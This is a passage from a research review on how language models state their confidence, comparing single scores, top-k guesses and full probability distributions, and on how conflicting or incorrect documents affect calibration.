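*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of prompts on five models, from the small open model Vicuna 13B to GPT-4. Besides top-k, it tried step-by-step reasoning, asking for a confidence in each reasoning step and multiplying these together, and "self-probing", in which the model judges its answer in a separate chat. With the plain prompt, most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The right prompt could lower ECE considerably, but the gain shrank for more capable models, and separating right answers from wrong ones remained hard. Measuring agreement among several sampled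 answers helped more with this, though no method was consistently best.

These studies left open whether a fixed total changes anything.

### The comparison with a full distribution

Wang and colleagues tested the fixed total on five question sets. Three are multiple-choice: MedQA (medical exam questions), MMLU-Pro (many subjects, including law and physics) and MedXpertQA (much harder medical questions). Two are open-ended. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning requires a diagnosis from a case report. HotpotQA normally comes with supporting passages, but the researchers left them out because they made the questions too easy for recent models. They kept only the diagnostic cases that GPT-5 could solve.

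The top-k prompt asked for two guesses. All three prompts that asked for numbers also told the model to reason first, which Tian and colleagues mostly did not do. The table gives averages over the three multiple-choice sets, and its last column gives ECE on the two open-ended sets.

| Model and request | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answer only | 0.714 | – | – | – | – |
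| GPT-4.1, stated confidence | 0.720 | 0.648 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4.1, top-k | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.197 | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4.1, distribution | 0.714 | 0.760 | 0.163 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 0.553 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, stated confidence | 0.535 | 0.658 | 0.426 | 0.425 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3-4B, top-k | 0.545 | 0.655 | 0.392 | 0.393 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-4B, distribution | 0.545 | 0.670 | 0.247 | 0.202 | 0.331 |

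Asking for a distribution instead of a single confidence score roughly halves expected calibration error (ECE) for both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Top-k prompting achieves about two thirds of that reduction for GPT-4.1 but does little for Qwen3-4B. DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3-30B are also best calibrated with the distribution and worst with the single score.

Asking for a distribution changes a model's stated confidence far more than its overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 answers 71.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with or without the distribution, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy changes by less than two percentage points at most. The model may still change individual answers, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others.

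Stated distributions also had a lower ECE than token probabilities from answer-only replies in all 16 pairings of model and question set that Wang and colleagues report, which cover four open models. They calculated the token-based confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, read after the model had finished its reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B's ECE was 0.259 from token probabilities and 0.091 from the distribution. One likely reason is that the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong.

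Another way of using token probabilities sometimes worked better than asking for a distribution. The researchers showed Mistral 3.2 its own reply and measured the probability it assigned to "True". This score beat the distribution on AUROC and Brier score for both MedQA and MMLU-Pro. With Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, however, the same method had an AUROC of only 0.535, barely better than guessing. A distribution is therefore a safer choice for an untested model, though not always the best one.

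The gap was smaller for GPT-5-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Averaged over all five sets, its ECE was 0.154 with a single score and 0.104 with a distribution, and most of the difference came from MedXpertQA. On HotpotQA, the two ECEs were nearly equal, at 0.084 and 0.082. Models from 2026 are more capable, so they may gain even less on questions of this difficulty.

### Whether the numbers are merely smaller

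Wang and colleagues also tested their prompt with parts removed. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 tends to lower the highest one, and these tests can separate that effect from better judgment. In one version, the model listed all the options with a confidence for each, but the confidences did not have to sum to 1. In another, a program divided each of those numbers by their total so that they summed to 1.

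| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro: ECE | MMLU-Pro: AUROC | MedXpertQA: ECE | MedXpertQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.715 | 0.564 | 0.551 |
| All options, no fixed total | 0.164 | 0.691 | 0.472 | 0.558 |
| Same numbers, divided by a program | 0.129 | 0.778 | 0.115 | 0.641 |
| Stated distribution | 0.045 | 0.812 | 0.290 | 0.656 |

Listing the options does little by itself to improve calibration. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 was about as badly calibrated when it gave nine or ten separate confidences as when it gave one, and its AUROC was slightly lower. The result was similar for Qwen3-4B when a top-k prompt asked for as many guesses as the question had options. Its ECE was 0.216, compared with 0.230 for two guesses and 0.091 for a stated distribution.

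The program's division can change how answers rank by confidence, as well as lower the confidences themselves. Suppose a model gives its top answer 0.9 on two questions, and the remaining options add up to 0.1 on the first question and 0.9 on the second. Division leaves the first confidence at 0.9 and cuts the second to 0.5. Temperature scaling of single scores can't change the ranking. The rise in AUROC from 0.691 to 0.778 shows that the confidences on the other options contain useful information.

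On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 does even better when it has to make the numbers add up itself. On MedXpertQA, however, its ECE is 0.115 when the program divides the numbers and 0.290 when the model makes them add up. The model gives the options similar confidences on these very hard questions, so the program's division produces low numbers, which are closer to the model's 39% accuracy. AUROC is slightly lower with the program's division, so most of the improvement in ECE comes from the smaller numbers.

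On the open-ended sets, by contrast, requiring a fixed total slightly weakened discrimination. Removing the requirement raised AUROC from 0.718 to 0.733 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.681 to 0.693 for Qwen3-4B, but worsened ECE for both. The program's division lowered AUROC below that of the stated distribution. A model that writes its own list of candidates may leave out plausible ones, which makes the total a weaker indicator of its uncertainty.

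The "None of the above" entry matters more for the weaker model, Qwen3-4B, because it more often fails to list the right answer. Removing the entry raised Qwen3-4B's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.322 to 0.594 and lowered its AUROC from 0.714 to 0.558, while GPT-4.1's ECE rose only from 0.170 to 0.211. Both models gave the entry more probability as their top confidence fell, as they should, except when top confidence was between 0.3 and 0.4, where the entry's probability dropped sharply.

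AUROC was higher with the distribution than with a single score in 25 of the 26 pairings of model and question set that don't involve the two long-reasoning models. The objection that the numbers are merely smaller is therefore wrong as a general claim. But the median gain was only about 0.03. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was much larger for GPT-4.1, at around 0.1, and close to zero for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's improvement is mostly a change in its overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling might have produced from its single scores. Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

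### Easy questions and hard ones

The averages combine very different results across question sets. Over 70% of GPT-4.1's improvement on multiple-choice questions comes from MedXpertQA. On MedQA, where GPT-4.1 is right 94% of the time, calibration was worse with a distribution than with a single score. GPT-4.1's ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.073, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.029 to 0.096.

Five of the eight models had a higher ECE with the distribution on MedQA, the same five that answered more than 80% of its questions correctly. They had little overconfidence to remove, so lowering their confidence probably made them underconfident. GPT-4.1's AUROC on MedQA still rose from 0.679 to 0.812, but the researchers tested it on at most 1,000 questions per set, so this figure is based on only about 60 wrong answers.

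On MedXpertQA, asking for a distribution helps a great deal but still leaves the models badly calibrated. Qwen3-4B answers about 17% of the questions correctly, and its average confidence works out at roughly 0.97 with a single score and 0.64 with a distribution. GPT-4.1's Brier score with a distribution is 0.309, but it would have scored 0.24 by stating its own accuracy of 40% every time. All eight models would have scored better on this set by always stating their own accuracy.

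The probabilities of the other options are no better there. Wang and colleagues scored Qwen3-4B's whole distributions on the scale from 0 to 2 and got 0.387 on MedQA, 0.452 on MMLU-Pro and 1.190 on MedXpertQA. Spreading the probability evenly over K options always scores 1 − 1/K, which is below 1, so the model's distributions were worse than an even split on MedXpertQA, the hardest set.

Mathematics produced the clearest failure. On the text-only problems of OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level questions, Qwen3-4B did worse on every measure with a distribution:

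| Qwen3-4B on OlympiadBench | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.734 | 0.741 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| Top-k | 0.684 | 0.774 | 0.271 | 0.281 |
| Distribution | 0.670 | 0.653 | 0.298 | 0.305 |

The researchers suggest that a mathematical derivation usually leads to one result, which leaves the model no plausible alternatives to list. To give a second answer, it would have to find another derivation or invent a number. Results on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, which come with answer options, fit this explanation. Asking for a distribution did no harm there, with a Brier score of 0.066 against 0.072 for a single score. Law improved the most of any MMLU-Pro subject, with its Brier score falling from 0.580 to 0.322.

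A distribution also takes more tokens to write, which makes each reply slower and more expensive. But when Wang and colleagues drew several replies to each MMLU-Pro question and added up the confidences for each answer, asking for distributions matched the best Brier score of the strongest rival method with about a sixth of the computation. A user who wants only one reply still pays more for a distribution.

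### Why naming alternatives might help

The usual explanation is that a model can give a single score without considering the alternatives to its preferred answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), which uses the same three requests as baselines, also gives this explanation.

In a 1984 psychology study, one of those behind the top-k prompt, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that people judged evidence about the death penalty more evenly when told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite result. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not have this effect. In 2010, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tested something closer to a stated distribution by having people divide the full range of possible values into intervals and give each a probability. The ranges derived from these probabilities contained the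 true value more often than ranges that people gave directly.

Asking a model to give probabilities to alternatives seems to improve calibration more than only telling it to consider them. Wang and colleagues tested a longer prompt that told the model to consider other approaches and list its uncertainties. For GPT-4.1, this did not improve on the short prompt for a single score. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.301 with the longer prompt, 0.290 with the short prompt and 0.170 with the distribution. For Qwen3-4B, the longer prompt lowered ECE from 0.647 to 0.455, and the distribution lowered it to 0.322.

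Research on what a single confidence score measures gives the explanation some support. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". The models did not know about this second step when they rated their confidence.

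If confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict the later choice only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right. For four models without long reasoning, the verbal ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness on both question sets, with AUROC higher by 0.05 to 0.26. For calibrated token probabilities, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was usually close to zero. Token probabilities also predicted correctness better than verbal ratings did, with AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

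These differences could arise even if the ratings contained only information about correctness, because a model that answered whenever its rating passed a threshold would also make choices that the rating predicts very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the later choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness. A single score thus seems to partly measure how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran did not test distributions, so it is unknown whether they reflect this readiness less than a single score does.

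Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that simply attributing an answer to a model can raise its confidence in that answer. They showed six open models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's, and asked the model to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested all four options this way, so the model had not chosen most of the answers placed in its turn.

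Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and expected calibration error (ECE) was higher by 0.179. The increase in stated percentages ranged from under two points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3-30B. The answer was the same in both cases, so the evidence could not justify the difference.

A distribution doesn't necessarily remove this bias, because the model generates every candidate in it. But if the bias inflates every candidate's probability by the same factor, requiring the probabilities to add up to a fixed total cancels it. For example, if two answers should get 0.4 and 0.2 and the bias raises both by half, their ratio is still two to one. A bias that favors only the first answer would change that ratio, so the fixed total wouldn't cancel it.

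Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, built a method on the same cancellation. They argue that a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. It might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. Their method has the model produce rival answers and then judge each one on its own. It divides the confidence in the main answer by the total for all of them:

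corrected confidence = f(main answer) / max(1, Σ f(all answers))

In the dam example, suppose the model gives 0.8 to 1968 and, asked separately, 0.7 to 1971. The total is 1.5, so the confidence in 1968 is divided by 1.5 and drops to 0.53. If the model had given 1971 only 0.1, the total would be 0.9, and the 0.8 would not change. A second, smaller model gives less weight to rival answers that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer. Without that step, the method did worse on one test than no correction, with an ECE of 0.358 compared with 0.240 uncorrected.

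In a test with Qwen3-8B and 1,000 trivia questions, the total was higher on average when the model's main answer was wrong. The program's division revealed the same useful information in GPT-4.1's confidences. However, the Qwen3-8B totals came from the token probability of "Yes", not from numbers the model wrote.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin object to asking about all the candidates in one prompt. A model given them together can use simple arithmetic to make its numbers add up, so the total no longer shows how inconsistent its judgments are. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model asked about advertising rules first gave its preferred option 0.60, then calculated that its probabilities added up to 1.15. It corrected the total by lowering the options it had rated least likely and left the 0.60 unchanged. That was still much lower than the 0.98 it had given the same option as a single score.

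A comparison by Wang and Stengel-Eskin comes close to testing the objection. They asked GPT-4.1 for ten guesses with probabilities in one reply, on short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. They then asked for the probability of each guess separately and divided each probability by the total. ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.213, but AUROC also fell, from 0.632 to 0.607. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE fell from 0.535 to 0.208 and AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.595. Asking separately therefore lowered ECE for both models but did not reliably improve discrimination. The prompt for ten guesses also did not require the probabilities to add up to a fixed total, so the result doesn't show that separate questions are better than a stated distribution.

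These studies make it plausible that a model's first answer distorts a single confidence score and that rival answers help correct it. None measured commitment or attribution when a model was asked for a probability distribution.

### Training with a calibration reward

Prompting takes a model's habits as they are. Reinforcement learning can change them by rewarding the replies that score best. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Wang and colleagues adapted to distributions. With c as the stated confidence and y as the outcome (1 or 0), the reward is the outcome minus the answer's Brier score:

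r = y − (c − y)²

A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.5, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses only 0.25. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

q² − (c − q)²

The model does best by stating q, as with the Brier score alone, but the first term also rewards it for being right more often. For distributions, Wang and colleagues applied this reward to the top answer and gave −1 to any reply whose probabilities did not sum to 1.

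They trained Qwen3-4B separately with each of the three requests, using MedQA for multiple choice and HotpotQA for open-ended questions. The table gives ECE after training.

| Qwen3-4B after training | Stated confidence | Top-k | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (used in training) | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.052 |
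| MedXpertQA | 0.688 | 0.581 | 0.451 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 0.454 | 0.260 | 0.156 |

After training, asking for a distribution instead of a single score makes much less difference than before on the kinds of questions used in training. A model that gets feedback on thousands of similar questions can learn how high a single score should be. On the other sets, the model is still clearly better calibrated when it gives a distribution, so what it learns that way seems to carry over better. But after the same training, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B was better calibrated on MedQA with a single score (ECE of 0.100) than with a distribution (0.125).

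Asking for a distribution may help partly because the model then produces lower confidence values from the start of training, so those values can be rewarded more often. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that this kind of training relies on confidence values that the model itself produces. A model that nearly always writes 0.95 will seldom try 0.5, and so will seldom be rewarded for it.

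Training also undid most of the harm from asking for a distribution on OlympiadBench. After training on 2,359 mathematics problems from another set, Qwen3-4B's accuracy with a distribution rose from 0.670 to 0.740 and its ECE fell from 0.305 to 0.205. With a single score, the same training gave an accuracy of 0.737 and an ECE of 0.229. The distribution's lead is small, and top-k had a slightly lower ECE than either, at 0.201. Most users can't retrain the model they use, so for open-ended mathematics, asking for a single score is still better than asking for a distribution.

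## What happens to confidence when the evidence conflicts

When a document contradicts a model's answer, the probability of that answer should usually fall. The model's confidence may not fall, because it refers to whichever answer the model ends up giving. In the artificial version of the dam question, a perfect reasoner with only the two blogs would give 1968 a probability of 0.69. Adding the registry, which contradicts both blogs, lowers that to 0.20 and gives 1971 a probability of 0.80, so confidence in the best answer rises from 0.69 to 0.80.

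A stated distribution would directly show the fall in the probability of 1968, whereas a single confidence score shows only the change from 0.69 to 0.80. The average of such scores can therefore stay level while many answers change.

### Correct and incorrect health documents

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, used HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. For example, one page on vaping warns of serious health effects and the other calls it harmless. The pages are written for general readers and are not medical literature.

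Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions with no document, with the correct one, with the incorrect one, and with both documents in each order. The answer-only prompt asked for "only YES or NO". No model stated its confidence as a number. The researchers instead used the higher of the normalized token probabilities for the two words. They also turned off reasoning in the two models that normally reason before answering.

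| Documents supplied (average of six models) | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.665 | 0.151 | 0.157 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.813 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.477 | 0.456 | 0.474 |
| Both, correct first | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.084 | 0.134 |
| Both, incorrect first | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.168 | 0.230 |

A single incorrect document makes confidence far less reliable than a visible conflict does. Expected calibration error (ECE) is eight times as high with the incorrect document alone as with the correct one alone, and confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy drops from 95% to 41%, while its average confidence works out at about 0.99 in both cases.

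Part of this comes from the instructions, which told the models to answer from the supplied text. A model that followed them perfectly would get every question wrong when the only document was incorrect. A grader who judged answers by what the evidence supports, rather than by what is true, would mark many of these answers as right. The two conditions with both documents are a better test, because the text itself contains a reason for doubt.

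Confidence falls when an incorrect document is added to a correct one, but by too little to match the drop in accuracy. When the incorrect document comes second, confidence drops by 0.048 on average, about half the 0.091 drop in accuracy. When it comes first, confidence drops by 0.060, less than a third of the 0.202 drop in accuracy.

The newest of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B, was much better calibrated. Its confidence fell by a little over 0.10 in both document orders, close to the drops of 0.11 and 0.13 in its accuracy, so its ECE stayed below 0.04. Four of the other five models had an ECE above 0.2 when the incorrect document came first. Newer models may therefore adjust their confidence better when given both documents. But Qwen3.5-9B answered only 36.5% of questions correctly when given the incorrect document alone.

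### Why a contradiction can make a model more certain

Four of the six models (Phi-4 and the three Qwen models) became more certain on average when a correct document was placed before the incorrect one they already had. Han and colleagues measured certainty as the gap in log-probability between the chosen answer and the alternative. If confidence reflected how much the sources agree, this gap should have narrowed.

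The likely explanation is that the models already knew most of the answers. They got 82% right with no document, so the incorrect page usually contradicted what they had learned in training, while the correct page agreed with it. Adding the correct page often switched a model from an answer supported only by the incorrect page to the opposite answer, supported by both the correct page and its training. Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 82.5%, so many answers must have changed, and for those the gap measures certainty in the new answer. The registry has the same effect on the perfect reasoner in the dam example.

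The order of the documents also matters. When the correct document came second, only two of the six models became more certain, and the average gap narrowed slightly. Han and colleagues conclude that a model's certainty often depends on which document dominates its answer rather than on whether the documents contradict each other. Consistent with this, when the models started with the correct document and then also received the incorrect one, the average gap narrowed for all six, whichever document came first. Expressed as confidence, the increases in certainty were at most 0.025, because these models' confidence was already close to 1.

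### The same documents in the opposite order

Reversing the order of the two documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first, which agrees with the bias towards earlier evidence described above. The difference ranged from 2.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be chance, to 19.3 points for Phi-4. Confidence barely changed with the order. When the correct document came second, average accuracy was 11.1 points lower, but average confidence was only 0.011 lower.

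One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The first page says that the right workouts can raise protective HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, and the second says that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Qwen3-8B gave YES a probability of 1.000 with the first page on top and 0.000 with the second on top. Both pages could be right, and the answer may depend on what counts as lowering cholesterol, so a probability near 0.5 would have been reasonable. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders would have given 0.5, but required running the model twice.

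### A score for deciding which answers to withhold

A system can use confidence to answer only the questions it is surest of and pass on the rest. With only an incorrect document, this made matters slightly worse. Accuracy on the most confident quarter of questions was 2.1 points lower than on all of them. Han and colleagues therefore combined confidence c with a second number, r:

score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

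Here r is the risk, meaning the estimated probability that the answer is both wrong and confident (above 0.7), and α, set to 0.5, balances confidence against risk. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.7 scores 0.125, while one with a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.35, so the system would answer the second question first. A simple classifier estimates the risk from the model's confidence measures and numerical representations of the question and documents. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questions, using their known answers.

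| Accuracy gain over ranking by confidence alone (percentage points) | Answering 75% | Answering 50% | Answering 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect document only | 7.2 | 20.4 | 33.4 |
| Both documents, incorrect first | 3.6 | 10.4 | 14.4 |

When Llama 3.1 8B was given only the incorrect document, its accuracy on roughly the top quarter of questions was 30% when ranked by confidence and 64% when ranked by the combined score. When it was given both documents with the incorrect one first, the accuracy was 70% when ranked by confidence and 89% when ranked by the combined score.

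These gains would be hard to reproduce outside the experiment because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each condition, and a real system has no label showing whether its only document is wrong. When they trained a classifier on drops in confidence instead of actual errors, it did no better than chance at finding errors with only the incorrect document (AUROC 0.460, against 0.718 for the main version). "Conflict-aware" is a loose name for the score, since a single document contains no conflict between sources. The classifier may partly learn which health topics a model tends to get wrong, which would not help with new topics.

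### Stated confidence with unhelpful passages

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models questions with several passages each and asked them to reason step by step, then write an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two had been trained to reason at length. When a search tool supplied three Wikipedia passages per question, average ECE across four question sets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. The grading rule accepted a reply only if it contained a listed answer word for word, so it would reject correct answers phrased differently. This may account for some of the error.

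To find the cause, the researchers compared a correct passage alone with the same passage plus two unhelpful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the unhelpful passages, which supported a wrong answer, covered the topic without answering the question, or were unrelated.

Passages that supported a wrong answer damaged calibration most, presumably because the models made more errors while their average stated confidence stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues report that ECE rose by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for a reasoning model built on Llama. The paper uses percentages both for relative changes and for points of ECE, so the exact size of the rise is unclear. On-topic and unrelated passages did raise average confidence. An unrelated passage contains no evidence for the answer, so the models seem to become more confident just because they have more text.

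The contradictory passages also outnumbered the correct one two to one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a contradiction from the effect of a majority.

Liu and colleagues then wrote rules for models to follow. If the passages contradict each other, or none of them answers the question, the model should fall back on what it learned in training. It should also ignore unrelated passages. A model that followed the first rule would discard good evidence along with bad. On the dam question, it would disregard the registry as well as the blogs.

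They tried putting the rules in the prompt and also training the models to follow them. The table gives averages over the four question sets, with three passages per question.

| Model | ECE: plain prompt | ECE: rules in prompt | ECE: after training | AUROC: plain prompt | AUROC: rules in prompt | AUROC: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
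| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.723 |

With the rules in the prompt, ECE fell for all four models, but AUROC fell for three of them. For those three, stated confidence matched accuracy more closely overall but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Only training improved both measures for every model.

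To create the training data, each model wrote several replies to questions from HotpotQA. In each reply, it judged every passage, then whether the passages agreed, before giving an answer and a confidence. The researchers kept replies in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, then chose those with the lowest Brier scores. About 2,000 examples were enough. Both reasoning models had a higher ECE after training on only the answers and confidences than with the plain prompt, so judging the passages seems to matter.

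The improvement carried over to passages from a real search tool, where Llama's ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.193. Using the probability the model assigned to "True" instead of its written confidence gave a higher ECE than the plain prompt for three of the four models. Every prompt that asked for a confidence asked for one number, so the study doesn't show whether asking for a distribution would have led to better calibration.

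### Contradicted, mixed and irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the evidence more finely, testing two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They started with a correct explanation for each question. In one version, they replaced every sentence with a conflicting one. In a mixed version, they kept the whole explanation and added contradictions of half its sentences. In another, they used a different question's explanation. They used Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt, so the models stated a single confidence.

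Each cell gives average stated confidence, then accuracy. The GPT-4o figures come from only 200 questions per set.

| Model and questions | No evidence | Correct | All contradicted | Mixed | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.94 |
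| GPT-4o, mathematics | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 0.74 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.07 |

With wholly contradicted evidence, confidence fell in five of the six rows, but only GPT-4o's drop, of about 0.05, was statistically significant. GPT-3.5's confidence on mathematics rose from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Seeing a wrong worked solution apparently made this model more confident than seeing no solution.

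A drop in confidence doesn't show that a model detected the contradiction, either. In three of the six rows, irrelevant evidence lowered confidence more than contradicted evidence did. For example, GPT-3.5's confidence in its science answers was lower after it read irrelevant text than after it read text that conflicted with the correct explanation.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that unrelated passages raise confidence, because Liu and colleagues added those passages to a correct one that the model could still use. Kim and colleagues replaced the correct explanation, which left the model with nothing useful to read.

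The models treated mixed evidence almost like correct evidence. Their answers were nearly as accurate as with the correct explanation alone, so their high confidence was mostly justified. GPT-3.5 on mathematics was again the exception. Conflicting health documents did much more harm. One reason may be that the mixed evidence always contained the complete correct explanation and only half as much contradiction. But in a further test on science questions, adding equal numbers of correct and contradictory sentences did no harm either. The models may have known these facts well enough to recognize the correct explanation.

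Whether confidence appears to rise or fall can depend on how it is measured. When all the evidence on science questions was contradicted, GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.88, but its average token probability rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Accuracy was about the same in the two runs. The rise is small and may be due to chance, but measuring only token probabilities would have shown no fall in confidence on these questions.

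Kim and colleagues also varied how reliable the evidence appeared while always including the correct answer. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source, was more detailed, was more recent or described an experiment. This sensitivity is necessary for weighing a registry against a blog. But the models answered less accurately with a reputable source than with an anonymous post, and less accurately with detailed evidence than with a general description, so the extra confidence was misplaced in those cases.

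These averages don't show whether contrary evidence lowers the probability of a model's original answer. In an example from the study, a model reads that animal cells get energy from chloroplasts and answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. The probability it now gives to mitochondria, the correct answer, is unknown. An experimenter could find out by asking the model for a probability distribution over possible answers, or for its confidence in one fixed statement before and after it reads the evidence.

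### One estimate or five

Jhang took the second approach. Each item has a description of a scene, a statement about it, and two extra sentences, one that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. Models gave the probability of the statement with no extra sentence and with each one, in separate conversations. Jhang also compared two prompts. One asked for a single probability, and the other asked for five estimates with weights that sum to 1, which Jhang combined into a weighted average.

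The main tests covered 15 configurations, meaning a model with particular settings, on 120 or 240 statements each. They ranged from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sensitivity to the new sentence is half the distance between the two later probabilities:

movement = (probability after the supporting sentence − probability after the opposing sentence) / 2

If a statement gets 80% after the supporting sentence and 35% after the opposing one, the movement is half the difference, or 22.5 points. The probability with no extra sentence doesn't affect this figure. The table shows six of the configurations, and answers of 5% or less or 95% or more count as extreme.

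| Model | Extreme answers: one estimate | Extreme answers: five estimates | Movement: one estimate | Movement: five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

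Asking for five weighted estimates reduced the proportion of extreme answers in all 15 configurations, by between 0.065 and 0.391. The effect on how far models moved their answers in response to new information ranged from a decrease of 13.7 points to an increase of 0.5. The largest decreases were in small open models, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no decrease.

Some of this loss comes from averaging. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the highest-weighted estimate moved more than the weighted average, which moved more than a plain average. For gpt-oss-120b, the plain average moved 5.9 points less than a single estimate, the weighted average moved 2.3 points less, and the highest-weighted estimate moved 1.7 points more. The weights therefore seem to contain some information about which estimates respond best to the evidence.

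Averaging doesn't fully explain the small models' results. When Qwen3-8B gave one number, it repeated its earlier probability after 23% of the supporting sentences. When it gave five estimates, it did so after only 5%, but the share of moves in the wrong direction rose from 14% to 34%. Giving five estimates made its numbers change more often, but they didn't follow the evidence more reliably.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, Jhang changed one part of the prompt at a time. Jhang used 30 statements and presented each extra sentence both as a fact and as something "someone said". The table averages movement over the two wordings.

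| Request | GPT-4o mini: movement | GPT-4.1 mini: movement |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| One estimate after a few sentences of reasoning | 19.7 | 21.2 |
| Five estimates, weights sum to 1 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| Five estimates, weights with no fixed total | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| Five estimates, no weights | 18.7 | 18.3 |

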